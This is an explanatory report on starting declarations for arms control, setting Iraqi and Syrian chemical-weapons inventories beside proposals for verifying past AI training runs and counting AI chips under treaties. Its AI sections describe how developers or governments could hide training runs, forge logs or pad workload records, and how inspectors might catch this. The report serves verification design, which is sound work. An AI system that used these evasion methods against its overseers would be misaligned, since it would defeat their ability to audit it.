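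In the last weeks before the war, Iraq tried to fill the gaps with physical evidence. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003) reports that Iraq promised UNMOVIC a method for measuring how much VX and anthrax it had destroyed, one of 30 unresolved issues on Blix's list. Blix told the Council on 7 March that Iraq was also digging up a site where it had destroyed weapons in 1991, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Inspectors asked for private interviews with 54 Iraqi scientists but held only 14. Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* adds that the inspectors left the country before they could question people who had taken part in destroying the anthrax.

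### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country and questioned the officials who had run the programmes. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical munitions, and found only a few old, abandoned ones.

Even with Iraq under occupation, the Iraq Survey Group could not fully account for the country's chemical and biological weapons. Its history of the chemical weapons depended heavily on Mahmud Firaj Bilal, the scientist who had supervised their destruction. The group called this a weakness and said it could not physically verify his story, although UN inspectors had confirmed parts of it. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the group concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared stocks of biological agents,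 but the group had no evidence to document complete destruction. Iraq had also kept some seed stocks, the small cultures from which it could have grown new agent.

Charles Duelfer, who led the group in 2004, told the US Senate that in his judgement Iraq had kept no stocks, but that he could not settle every question definitively, RFE/RL reports. He based his conclusion on the long search and on witnesses who no longer had a government to protect, but nobody produced an exact figure for the anthrax.

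### Syria declares 1,300 tonnes

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,100 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to dismantle Syria's chemical arsenal. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do.

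Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production facilities and a total of 26 locations connected with the programme. Foreign ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other member states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

That July, US Secretary of State John Kerry said the deal had removed all of Syria's chemical weapons. But the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, as Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025) points out.

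### The Declaration Assessment Team

The OPCW set up its Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to find out what was missing from Syria's declaration. The team visited sites, took samples, interviewed people from the programme and asked for documents. When the evidence conflicted with the declaration, the team opened an "outstanding issue" and asked Syria for an explanation. Syria could supply new facts or amend its declaration, and the team would close the issue if the new account fitted the evidence.

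A sample from Barzah, a research centre near Damascus, contained a chemical that could have formed when a substance on the Convention's strictest list reacted with water. Two years later, Syria had still not adequately explained the chemical, according to Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). Syria and the OPCW also disagreed about a facility that the OPCW considered a weapons plant and that Syria said it had never used as one.

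Some of Syria's first omissions may have been mistakes, since the government had to write its declaration within weeks and during a civil war. That explanation had become less convincing by 2016, when the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". The Assad government never satisfied the inspectors, though it amended its declaration 20 times, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

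*Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) reports that the OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved 7 by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Nineteen issues were also open in November 2020, so inspectors presumably found new ones about as fast as they closed old ones.

The attacks gave other states another reason to doubt the declaration. In July 2020, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind three attacks in March 2017, declare all its remaining weapons, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended its voting rights. Assad stayed in power for more than three years after that.

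### After Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW in. A new Office of Special Missions took over the Declaration Assessment Team's work in June 2025. The OPCW had information that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones might have been connected to the programme. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. They had also found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels and received 37 boxes of documents.

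Syria's new government cooperated, but some evidence was still lost when 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The government opened an investigation. Inspectors also had to leave the country for several weeks in spring 2026 because of the security situation.

In May, they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syria's envoy to the OPCW put the number of munitions at more than 70 and said the chemicals included raw ingredients for sarin. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council the discovery disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. The find shows that Assad's declaration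 was incomplete. Without knowing the age of the bombs, we can't tell whether Syria made new weapons after 2014, because it could have built them earlier and hidden them.

In June 2026, Syria filed three more amendments, bringing the total to at least 23. The amendments added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* and Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all unfilled.

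Syria regained its voting rights on 9 July, although it still had not met the original condition of completing every measure it had failed to complete in 2020. In November 2025, the member states had allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights in view of any progress, choosing to reward cooperation without waiting for a complete declaration.

In October, the government said it had handed over more than 100,000 documents but warned that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed others, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 24 November that inspectors had found more equipment earlier that month, probably for producing or using chemical weapons. SANA, Syria's state news agency, carried her remarks in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا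 في تدمير أسلحة*. The Syrian delegation in The Hague asked for a timetable to finish the inspections and destruction, Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports.

### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

On paper, the Convention gave other states a much stronger way to test Assad's declaration than the special inspection North Korea refused. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets and can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land.

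No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW's May 2026 report lists the decisions under which it works in Syria, and none of them is a request for such an inspection.

The accusing state takes most of the risk. It has to name a place, which may reveal how it gets its intelligence, and the accused state then has several days to remove evidence. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim the inspection cleared it, and other states will be less likely to believe the next accusation. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. Each year without a request for an inspection probably makes the first one harder to make, because it would seem a more serious step.

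Syria's accusers also had a less confrontational option than demanding a challenge inspection. In September 2013, the Executive Council decided that inspectors could visit any site that a member state linked to the Syrian programme, unless the director-general considered the visit unwarranted. But inspectors still needed the Assad government's help to move around safely in a war, as they would have in a challenge inspection. Since 2025, inspectors have been able to visit suspected sites with the new government's support, so other states have had little reason to demand a challenge inspection.

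### Two opposite errors

Governments drew conclusions about both countries that the inspectors had not reached. They treated a gap in Iraq's accounts as proof of a stockpile, although Blix had warned against assuming that the missing items existed. Some governments also treated the destruction of everything on Syria's list as proof that the list was complete, while the OPCW kept reporting that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete.

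Acting on Syria's incomplete declaration was probably still right. It removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Assad's forces could otherwise have used or the Islamic State group might have captured. Inspectors did not need to know the total, because the Convention bans all chemical weapons and destroying any part of the stockpile was useful. Supervised destruction had also worked in Iraq, where, according to the Commonwealth Institute, UN inspectors disposed of 411 tonnes of bulk chemical agent and demolished the entire Al-Hakam biological weapons plant.

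The 2013 disarmament process did not end chemical attacks in Syria. Government forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Destroying declared stocks could not have removed chlorine, which has many civilian uses. Sarin has no such uses, so the 2017 attack was strong evidence that Syria had kept or rebuilt part of its programme. Defence24 argues that the 2013 process reduced international pressure on Syria without revealing the whole programme. Syria had made its declaration under threat of air strikes, and that threat was much weaker by the time inspectors knew what to ask.

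Syria's declaration was false but still useful to inspectors. It committed Assad's government to a written account, and when he fell, inspectors already had a list of contradictions to investigate and places to visit.

Each new Iraqi disclosure damaged the government's credibility, because the same government had signed the previous one. Syria's amendments of June 2026 instead helped it regain its vote, because its new leaders could blame the omissions on Assad. Most governments that find an error in their declaration will have nobody else to blame, so they will be tempted to hide it unless the AI agreement lets parties correct honest errors without penalty.

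## Checking past training runs and the models they produced

Like Iraq, AI developers would find it hard to prove what they had done before inspectors arrived. Their past training runs took place before anyone had agreed what to log. The surviving records belong to the party under inspection, and most are computer files, without the paper and ink that a laboratory could date in South Africa's plant records.

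Most research on verifying AI work deals with future runs, for which inspectors could install sensors or agree on records in advance. Some of these methods also work on past runs if the developer kept the right files.

### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues would check whether a party did its declared work as stated and whether that work complied with the rules. They would also look for undeclared work and undeclared chips. Compliance hardly matters for an initial declaration, because a run that ended before the agreement could not have broken it. Chip tracing and searches for hidden sites deal with undeclared chips.

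To confirm a declared training run, inspectors can examine its files. To rule out undeclared runs, they have to use compute accounting to look for chip-hours that the declared work doesn't explain, since they have no files to examine. Errors in the chip count or in the checks on declared runs make the result less reliable.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

The number of chip-hours available depends on when the chips arrived. If a company had 4,000 H100s for the first half of a year and 10,000 for the second half, it could have supplied about 61 million chip-hours that year. Multiplying the current stock by the hours in a full year would give 88 million, which is 43% too high. Inspectors therefore need dated delivery and installation records as well as a count of the chips.

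They then have to convert the declared runs into chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest a version of the hardware formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

They propose that inspectors assume a high utilisation. If inspectors assumed 35% but the developer achieved 50%, the run would have finished earlier than the inspectors thought, and the developer could have used the time saved for something else.

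However, assuming high utilisation penalises an honest developer whose chips ran slowly. Suppose the company declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the run should have taken 16.9 million chip-hours, but if the chips ran at 35%, it took 24.1 million. The unexplained 7.2 million chip-hours would be enough for another run of about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers to reach the assumed efficiency, but that doesn't help with runs that have already finished. For those, inspectors would have to accept the lower utilisation if the logs supported it and a test on similar chips gave the same speed.

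Baker and colleagues also describe two methods based on measuring the chips' electricity use. Inspectors could convert total electricity use into a number of operations, or check whether the power draw rises and falls over time as it should for the declared work. The conversion is difficult even with good sensors, because the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy varies with number format, memory use, clock speed and temperature. For past work, inspectors would have only the power readings that the operator kept.

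Past computing used to serve customers can also be hard to check. Inspectors can rerun a sample of old prompts through the model, but only if the company stored them, and some companies promise customers that they won't. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that has cut back its research and uses 51% of its computing to serve customers. If such a company had deleted its prompts, inspectors would have to estimate about half of its past computing from sales records.

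A developer could also hide a run by reporting work it never did to account for the computing the run used. Inspectors can look for near-duplicate entries, ask the developer to reproduce a sample of the results, and consider whether the work makes commercial sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

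Dean and Larsen propose that companies record every workload in a database, with details such as its chip-hours and type. They do not consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For the company with 61 million chip-hours, 6% is 3.7 million, enough for a run larger than DeepSeek-V3's. Records from past years were not designed for this purpose, so their error would probably be larger.

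### What inspectors could ask for

| Evidence | What inspectors can learn from it | Could the developer fabricate it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The model exists, how large it is and what it can do | Hardly, because working weights come only from training |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during the run) | The stages the model went through | With difficulty, if inspectors re-run samples |
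| Training code | How the run worked and how many operations each token needed | Easily, unless re-running it reproduces the checkpoints |
| Data fingerprints | Whether data shown now match data fixed earlier | Yes, unless an outsider received the fingerprints at the time |
| Scheduler logs | Which jobs used which chips, and for how long | Yes, though they must agree with other records |
| Power and billing records | When a site was busy and who paid for it | The developer's copies, yes; a supplier's copies only with its help |
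| Staff interviews | Runs missing from the files, and reasons for gaps | Staff can lie, but many people must give the same story |

The final weights are the hardest item to fake, but they are among the least informative about past training. DeepSeek-V3's weights, for example, don't show how many tokens the developer used to train it.

Logs from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, come closest to a direct record of past runs. They also cover failed and trial runs that produced no model. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* suggests that an agreement could compel data centres to hand over logs of how they used their computers, but warns that each added assurance may expose valuable information. A rival could use a complete job log to work out which experiments failed and what the company planned to do next.

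A developer can edit a training log in minutes, so inspectors should compare it with records that someone else holds, such as the cloud company's invoices if the developer rented its chips or the electricity company's meter readings if it owned them. A run on 2,048 chips at roughly one kilowatt each, including cooling, would add about two megawatts to a site's demand while it lasted. Inspectors could easily miss that in the monthly bill for a large site with many other jobs. If a developer and its suppliers all answer to the same government, that government may have told them to make their records agree.

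Staff are then the most independent source, because a large run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models. Some will have since moved to other companies or countries. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who has reported something. Each employee would read the parts of the declaration about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's officials can see, and tell the inspectors whether those parts are accurate. A government could still defeat this by involving only a few loyal people in a run, and fewer people may need to know about a run as AI does more of the programming.

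### Re-running part of a run

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of data. Repeating a step with the same starting weights, code, data and random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices) should produce almost the same new weights. Inspectors can therefore load one checkpoint, repeat the steps up to the next one and compare the result with the developer's file. The files must include the optimiser's state, a running record of recent adjustments that the program uses to calculate the next one.

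*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, rejects repeating the whole run because that would take as much computing as the original. Repeating a sample takes much less. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints during a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Repeating 50 of the intervals between them would take about 133,000 chip-hours instead of 2.66 million. The sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one false interval if a tenth of the intervals were false, but only a 5% chance if just one were. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a few intervals and running tests that need little computing on all of them, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

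Inspectors must choose the sample after the developer can no longer change its files. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific training runs, uses cryptographic hashes for this. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code. At the end of each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a combined hash of the checkpoints. A random number generated afterwards determines which intervals to check. The scientist can then delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage.

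For a run that ended before the agreement, the developer could hash all the surviving checkpoints on the day of the declaration. This would stop the developer from preparing only the intervals it expected inspectors to choose. The hashes would not show that the files had existed before that day. If the developer had already deleted most of the checkpoints, inspectors could re-run only the intervals that were left.

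Inspectors need to check the starting weights separately. If a developer presented a half-trained model as the start of its run, every later interval could be genuine, but the declaration would leave out the earlier computing. Most large models start from random numbers that a program generates from a short seed. Inspectors can run the same program with the declared seed and see if they get the declared starting weights. A half-trained model would fail this test, because no short seed would reproduce it.

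### Why honest results differ, and by how much

Repeating a training run will rarely give exactly the same result, even if the developer is honest. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits will round 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 will again leave it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The chips in a large cluster add up millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on which part finishes first.

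Developers can force a fixed order, and according to Baker and colleagues, Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. A fixed order slows training somewhat on Nvidia's chips, so developers probably didn't use one for many past runs. Results also vary with the chip model and software version. If the developer has scrapped the original chips, inspectors may have to find others of the same type or allow a wider margin for differences.

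*SciCheck* compares the discrepancy with how far the weights moved during the interval:

relative deviation = distance between the re-run and declared end weights ÷ distance between the declared start and end weights

Dividing by the movement matters because the steps often become very small towards the end of training. Suppose a developer did no training in an interval and submitted almost the same weights twice. With a fixed tolerance, inspectors might accept the interval because the re-run would end close to the declared weights. But the declared weights would have barely moved, so the relative deviation would be very large.

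To set the tolerance, inspectors could run the same honest interval many times on different machines, record the deviations, and then do the same with intervals they had deliberately falsified, for example by using the wrong data. In a hypothetical case where the honest deviations never exceeded 2% and the false ones never fell below 30%, any limit in between would separate them. The method works only if there is such a gap. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments, random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Shorter intervals help preserve the gap, because rounding differences have less time to grow, but they require more checkpoints.

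### What researchers have tested

The idea of partial re-running predates the debate about AI treaties. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that a developer hash its training data and save checkpoints, and that the verifying party choose which batches to check. In 2021, other researchers published a similar scheme, proof-of-learning, which was meant to let developers prove that they owned a model by keeping the run's settings, data order and checkpoints, which only the original trainer should have. Later research showed that a dishonest developer could cheat in early schemes of this kind.

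In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set a more ambitious goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The developer has to convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights, and therefore how much data and computing it used. They added two main checks. First, the developer commits to a random seed before training, so it can't choose a convenient one. Second, the verifier tests whether a particular piece of text was in the data from the steps just before a checkpoint. Models temporarily memorise what they have just seen, so the checkpoint should do unusually well on that data. In their experiments, these procedures caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

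Only the memorisation check works fully for an initial declaration, because nobody can commit to a seed after a run has finished. It also needs checkpoints saved during the run, because the memorisation effect fades as training continues.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues still described the experimental tests of these methods as limited, and warned that someone might find new ways to cheat. They also pointed out that random data order, one of the best defences, does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. This is a serious gap for models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

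*SciCheck* combines re-running with statistical tests, because statistics alone can't show that anyone carried out the run. According to its description, an honest interval matches when re-run, apart from rounding differences, while one with altered calculations or the wrong data does not. But a government trying to hide a training run has far more money and computing power for deception than a scientist trying to publish a result, so the scheme would need much tougher tests before two rival governments could rely on it.

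### Declaring a model without revealing it

A developer can identify each model on its list by a hash of the weights. A common type of hash is 64 characters long, whatever the size of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the weights, or to make a second file with the same hash, so the other party can keep the hash without learning anything useful about the model. If inspectors later find a model running in a data centre, they can calculate its hash on a machine that both sides trust. A match means the weights are exactly the ones the developer declared.

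Developers can also hash a file in pieces, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a developer prove that one piece belongs to the whole without showing the others. For a million pieces, the proof requires only about 20 hashes. A developer could show inspectors a few training documents and use the tree to prove that they came from the collection it had declared.

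A hash commits the developer to a specific file but does not show that the file is a working model, because a developer could hash random numbers. Inspectors therefore need to load the file at least once, count its parameters and test what it can do.

Hashes also can't show that two models are related, because any change to a file gives it a completely different hash. Companies often convert a model to a shorter number format to make it run faster, which changes almost every number in the file. These harmless conversions would add many new entries to the list, so the developer should also declare which model each version came from. Inspectors could check that claim by repeating the conversion.

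### Models missing from the list

Hashes cannot show that a party has no other models, so inspectors would have to look for signs that someone trained an undeclared model, used it or made another model with it.

Internal models that a company never released are the most important case, because outsiders can't see them. A large training run should leave a gap in the compute accounts, at least if it used declared chips. People who worked on the model may also mention it in interviews. Inspectors could also find the model when it is used. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for every model in large-scale use. Inspectors could then select some of a data centre's recent outputs and check that a declared model reproduces them. This is easier than repeating training, because developers can make a finished model's outputs exactly repeatable by fixing the random seed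 and doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. But an undeclared model could still run undetected on a small number of chips.

Fine-tuned variants are much harder to find through compute accounts. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 0.2% of the reported chip-hours, far below any realistic margin of error. Companies may also have thousands of variants, most of them unimportant. A workable declaration would probably list every model trained from scratch above a certain size, and only those variants that took substantial further training, as the EU's one-third rule does. The list would omit some dangerous variants that take little compute to make, such as a model whose developer has removed its safeguards.

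If a model was distilled from another, its training data can lead inspectors to the original. Baker and colleagues suggest asking developers to show where a random sample of their data came from and, for synthetic text, to produce the program that generated it. DeepSeek would have had to produce the internal version of R1 that wrote examples for V3. If the model that wrote the text is not on the developer's list, inspectors have found an omission. The method fails if the text came from another company's model, since the developer can't produce that model and may not want to admit using it.

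A model that performs much better than its declared compute would suggest may also have learned from an undeclared model. But developers keep finding more efficient methods, so such performance is a reason to ask questions and doesn't prove that an undeclared model was used.

### How ready the tools are

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. One approach would need new monitoring hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with confidential tests. Neither the hardware nor the separate data centre could recover measurements from before it was installed, though the separate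 data centre could re-run samples from old training runs.

Baker and colleagues reached a similar view the same month. They expected that parties could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress, but that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. They also found few people working on the specific problems. They listed $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one type of monitoring device and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

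Companies were developing some of the tools by mid-2026. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Amodo Design re-runs parts of a data centre's work to confirm that the centre is using an approved model and not training a new one. Lucid Computing is building software that would run in a protected area of the chip and give outsiders a yes or no answer about what the chip is doing. Both methods need the inspected party's cooperation, and neither can detect training in a hidden data centre. According to the article, the US government considered the technology too immature to support a treaty.

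AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who worked on site, questioned employees and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a run that starts after the inspectors arrive. If the run ended two years before they arrived, they could still question employees but would learn little from the hardware.

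*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) is more cautious. Its author, who says he is not an expert and used AI for much of the research, wrote in December 2026 that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. A shutdown would make it easier to rule out new runs, but governments would still need some account of existing models. For now, they would have to piece it together from company files, suppliers' records and interviews, and re-run samples where the checkpoints survive.

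## Proposed AI agreements and how each would set its starting count

At least four recent proposals for AI agreements would need a starting count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a joint American and Chinese regime called Plan A. Mark Daley, in War on the Rocks, considers a narrower deal in which the two countries warn each other of large training runs. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in an Uppsala University series, proposes an international inspectorate.

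| Proposal | What the parties count first | Who receives the count | What happens if someone doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Existing AI chips, down to very small clusters | A technical body under a US-Chinese council | Challenge inspections and intelligence work, with sanctions for violators |
| Plan A | Existing AI chips | Both governments | Each side's auditors inspect the other's data centres |
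| Daley's warning deal | Chips that the deal covers, then planned large runs | A joint secretariat | The secretariat asks for managed access |
| Uppsala inspectorate | No separate opening count | A new international organisation | Unusual data trigger an inspection automatically |

### A limit of two servers

MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3's training run, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit. People could keep using existing models. To make the thresholds enforceable, the treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which fill two ordinary servers, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

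The chip limit is so low because a few chips can do a lot of training if they run long enough. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in five years.

The starting count would come from compulsory reporting, sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers, and searches by police and intelligence agencies. The chips would then go to monitored facilities, where inspectors could count them on arrival. If a government declared 100,000 chips and delivered 90,000, it would have to explain the other 10,000. If somebody later found 17 H100s running in an unmonitored warehouse, that would be a violation regardless of the original declaration. The INF Treaty's ban on the SS-20 had the same advantage, because finding a banned missile would show a violation even if the starting count was wrong.

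The main difficulty is finding the chips. Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents are already hard to detect by satellite, and 16 H100-equivalents would fit in a cupboard, so the search would have to rely mostly on sales records and informants.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side's auditors can inspect these sites. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres have to register and accept inspections, and buyers need permission to resell chips.

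*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander explains that most are in data centres too big to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia would lead to the rest. He takes the figure from the plan's supplement on covert projects. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the plan's modelling of such projects a "current best guess".

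The governments would need to know the total number of chips to know that they had found 98.5% of them. Aqib Zakaria's estimates for ChinaTalk put about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, but the low and high ends of his ranges add up to 1.1 million and 3.0 million. The 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss would be only 27,000 of the 1.8 million. The governments could reach that precision only with the production records of China's chip factories and a reliable account of what smugglers had delivered. Plan A would put auditors in the factories, but they could not observe production from before they arrived.

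Those 27,000 chips could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year at 40% utilisation, a hundred times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Even so, Alexander reports, the plan estimates that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from its hidden 1.5%, and the agreement is intended to achieve its purpose before then. He also expects better chips and algorithms to reduce the hardware needed for dangerous AI, which would make the hidden stock more dangerous every year even if it didn't grow.

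A percentage limit also treats the two countries unequally. The United States has about eight times as much AI computing power as is located in China, so 1.5% missing from the US total would be about 216,000 H100-equivalents. China would have good reason to ask for a limit on the number of missing chips instead.

Even with a complete count, the agreement could still collapse. *Additional research for Plan A* cites researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan would hold a large stock of computing power back from AI research, and that governments could quickly redirect it to that research. A complete count would give each side an accurate figure for how fast the other could resume.

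### Advance warning of large runs

Daley's deal would require each country to declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it, and to let the other monitor it, but would set no ceiling. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare a narrow selection of those records with chip inventories, and could ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

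Past training runs would matter little under this deal, and the chip inventory could be much rougher than under MIRI's treaty. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a secret run would need about 32,500 H100s to reach it in 90 days. With only a few thousand chips missing from the inventory, the same run would take years.

Daley presents the deal as a test case and does not claim that the two governments want it. Daley assumes that both expect the competition to continue and that neither expects a small lead to last. If the leading country thought it could gain a permanent advantage, it would have no reason to join, because advance warning would only help its rival.

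### Who inspects whom

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms had the parties inspect each other, and 4.9% used inspectors from an international institution. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% used institutional inspectors. They think this is because a large group of states can't easily organise hundreds of mutual inspections, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

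The paper presents this as a strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate. The figures only partly support that view, because more than half of the multilateral mechanisms used something else. The sample is also small, and mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent. For an agreement between just the United States and China, the same figures point towards mutual inspection.

Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties did. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with national technical means were in bilateral treaties, and the paper concludes that such a clause would be new in a multilateral treaty. But the multilateral CFE Treaty contained one, so AI negotiators would have at least one text to copy.

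The proposed inspectorate would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when the data looked odd or a state asked. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a government must make the accusation.

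An automatic trigger still needs a starting point, because detecting abnormal electricity use at a site requires knowing what is normal there. If a company had been running a secret project since before monitoring began, its electricity use would look steady. A system that checked 1,000 sites a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them would also send inspectors on 120 unnecessary visits a year. A host government could refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea did.

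In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called on the United Nations to consider a similar international body that could verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The United States and China did not sign the call.

### What inspectors learn besides the count

Daley borrows an argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state has to see enough of its rival's forces to judge whether the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later crisis or war. The two can agree only if some level of access would reassure one side and still be safe for the other to give. Sometimes no such level exists, and they keep arming even though both would be better off with limits. The Warsaw Pact may have faced this problem in Vienna, when it refused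 to reveal the strength of its divisions.

An inspector counting chips in a data centre will also see the power supply and cooling plant, which show where an attack would do the most damage. The cabling may reveal how a developer connects its chips for training, which competitors would like to know. If part of the building is used for military work, the operator may not want to admit that this part exists. A full list of sites would give a rival many potential targets on the first day of the agreement.

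China would have another reason to hesitate. Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of Zakaria's estimate of the chips in the country. If China declared them with their serial numbers, American investigators could trace them to the dealers who sold them. Beijing would probably demand a promise that nobody would use the declaration to enforce export controls, and Washington would find that promise hard to make.

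Managed access is the usual answer to this problem. An operator could cover screens and cabling, pause sensitive work and lead inspectors along an agreed route. This works well for counting chips, because inspectors can learn little from a serial number about how a chip has been used.

The parties could protect the list of sites in a similar way. Each government would announce its total number of chips and hand over a combined hash of its site list, which would commit it to the list without revealing the sites. The other side would pick entries by number, and the declaring government would reveal only those sites and open them to inspectors. If satellite images showed a suspicious building, the government could prove the building was on the list by revealing only that entry. Each entry would also have to include a secret random number, so that the other side couldn't hash the addresses of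 data centres it already knew about and look for matches.

Such methods reduce the exposure but don't end it, and Daley warns that progress in AI could make the problem worse. As software gets better at finding hidden training runs in logs, it will also get better at extracting secrets from those logs. Governments may respond by releasing less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

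### Three inspections or seven

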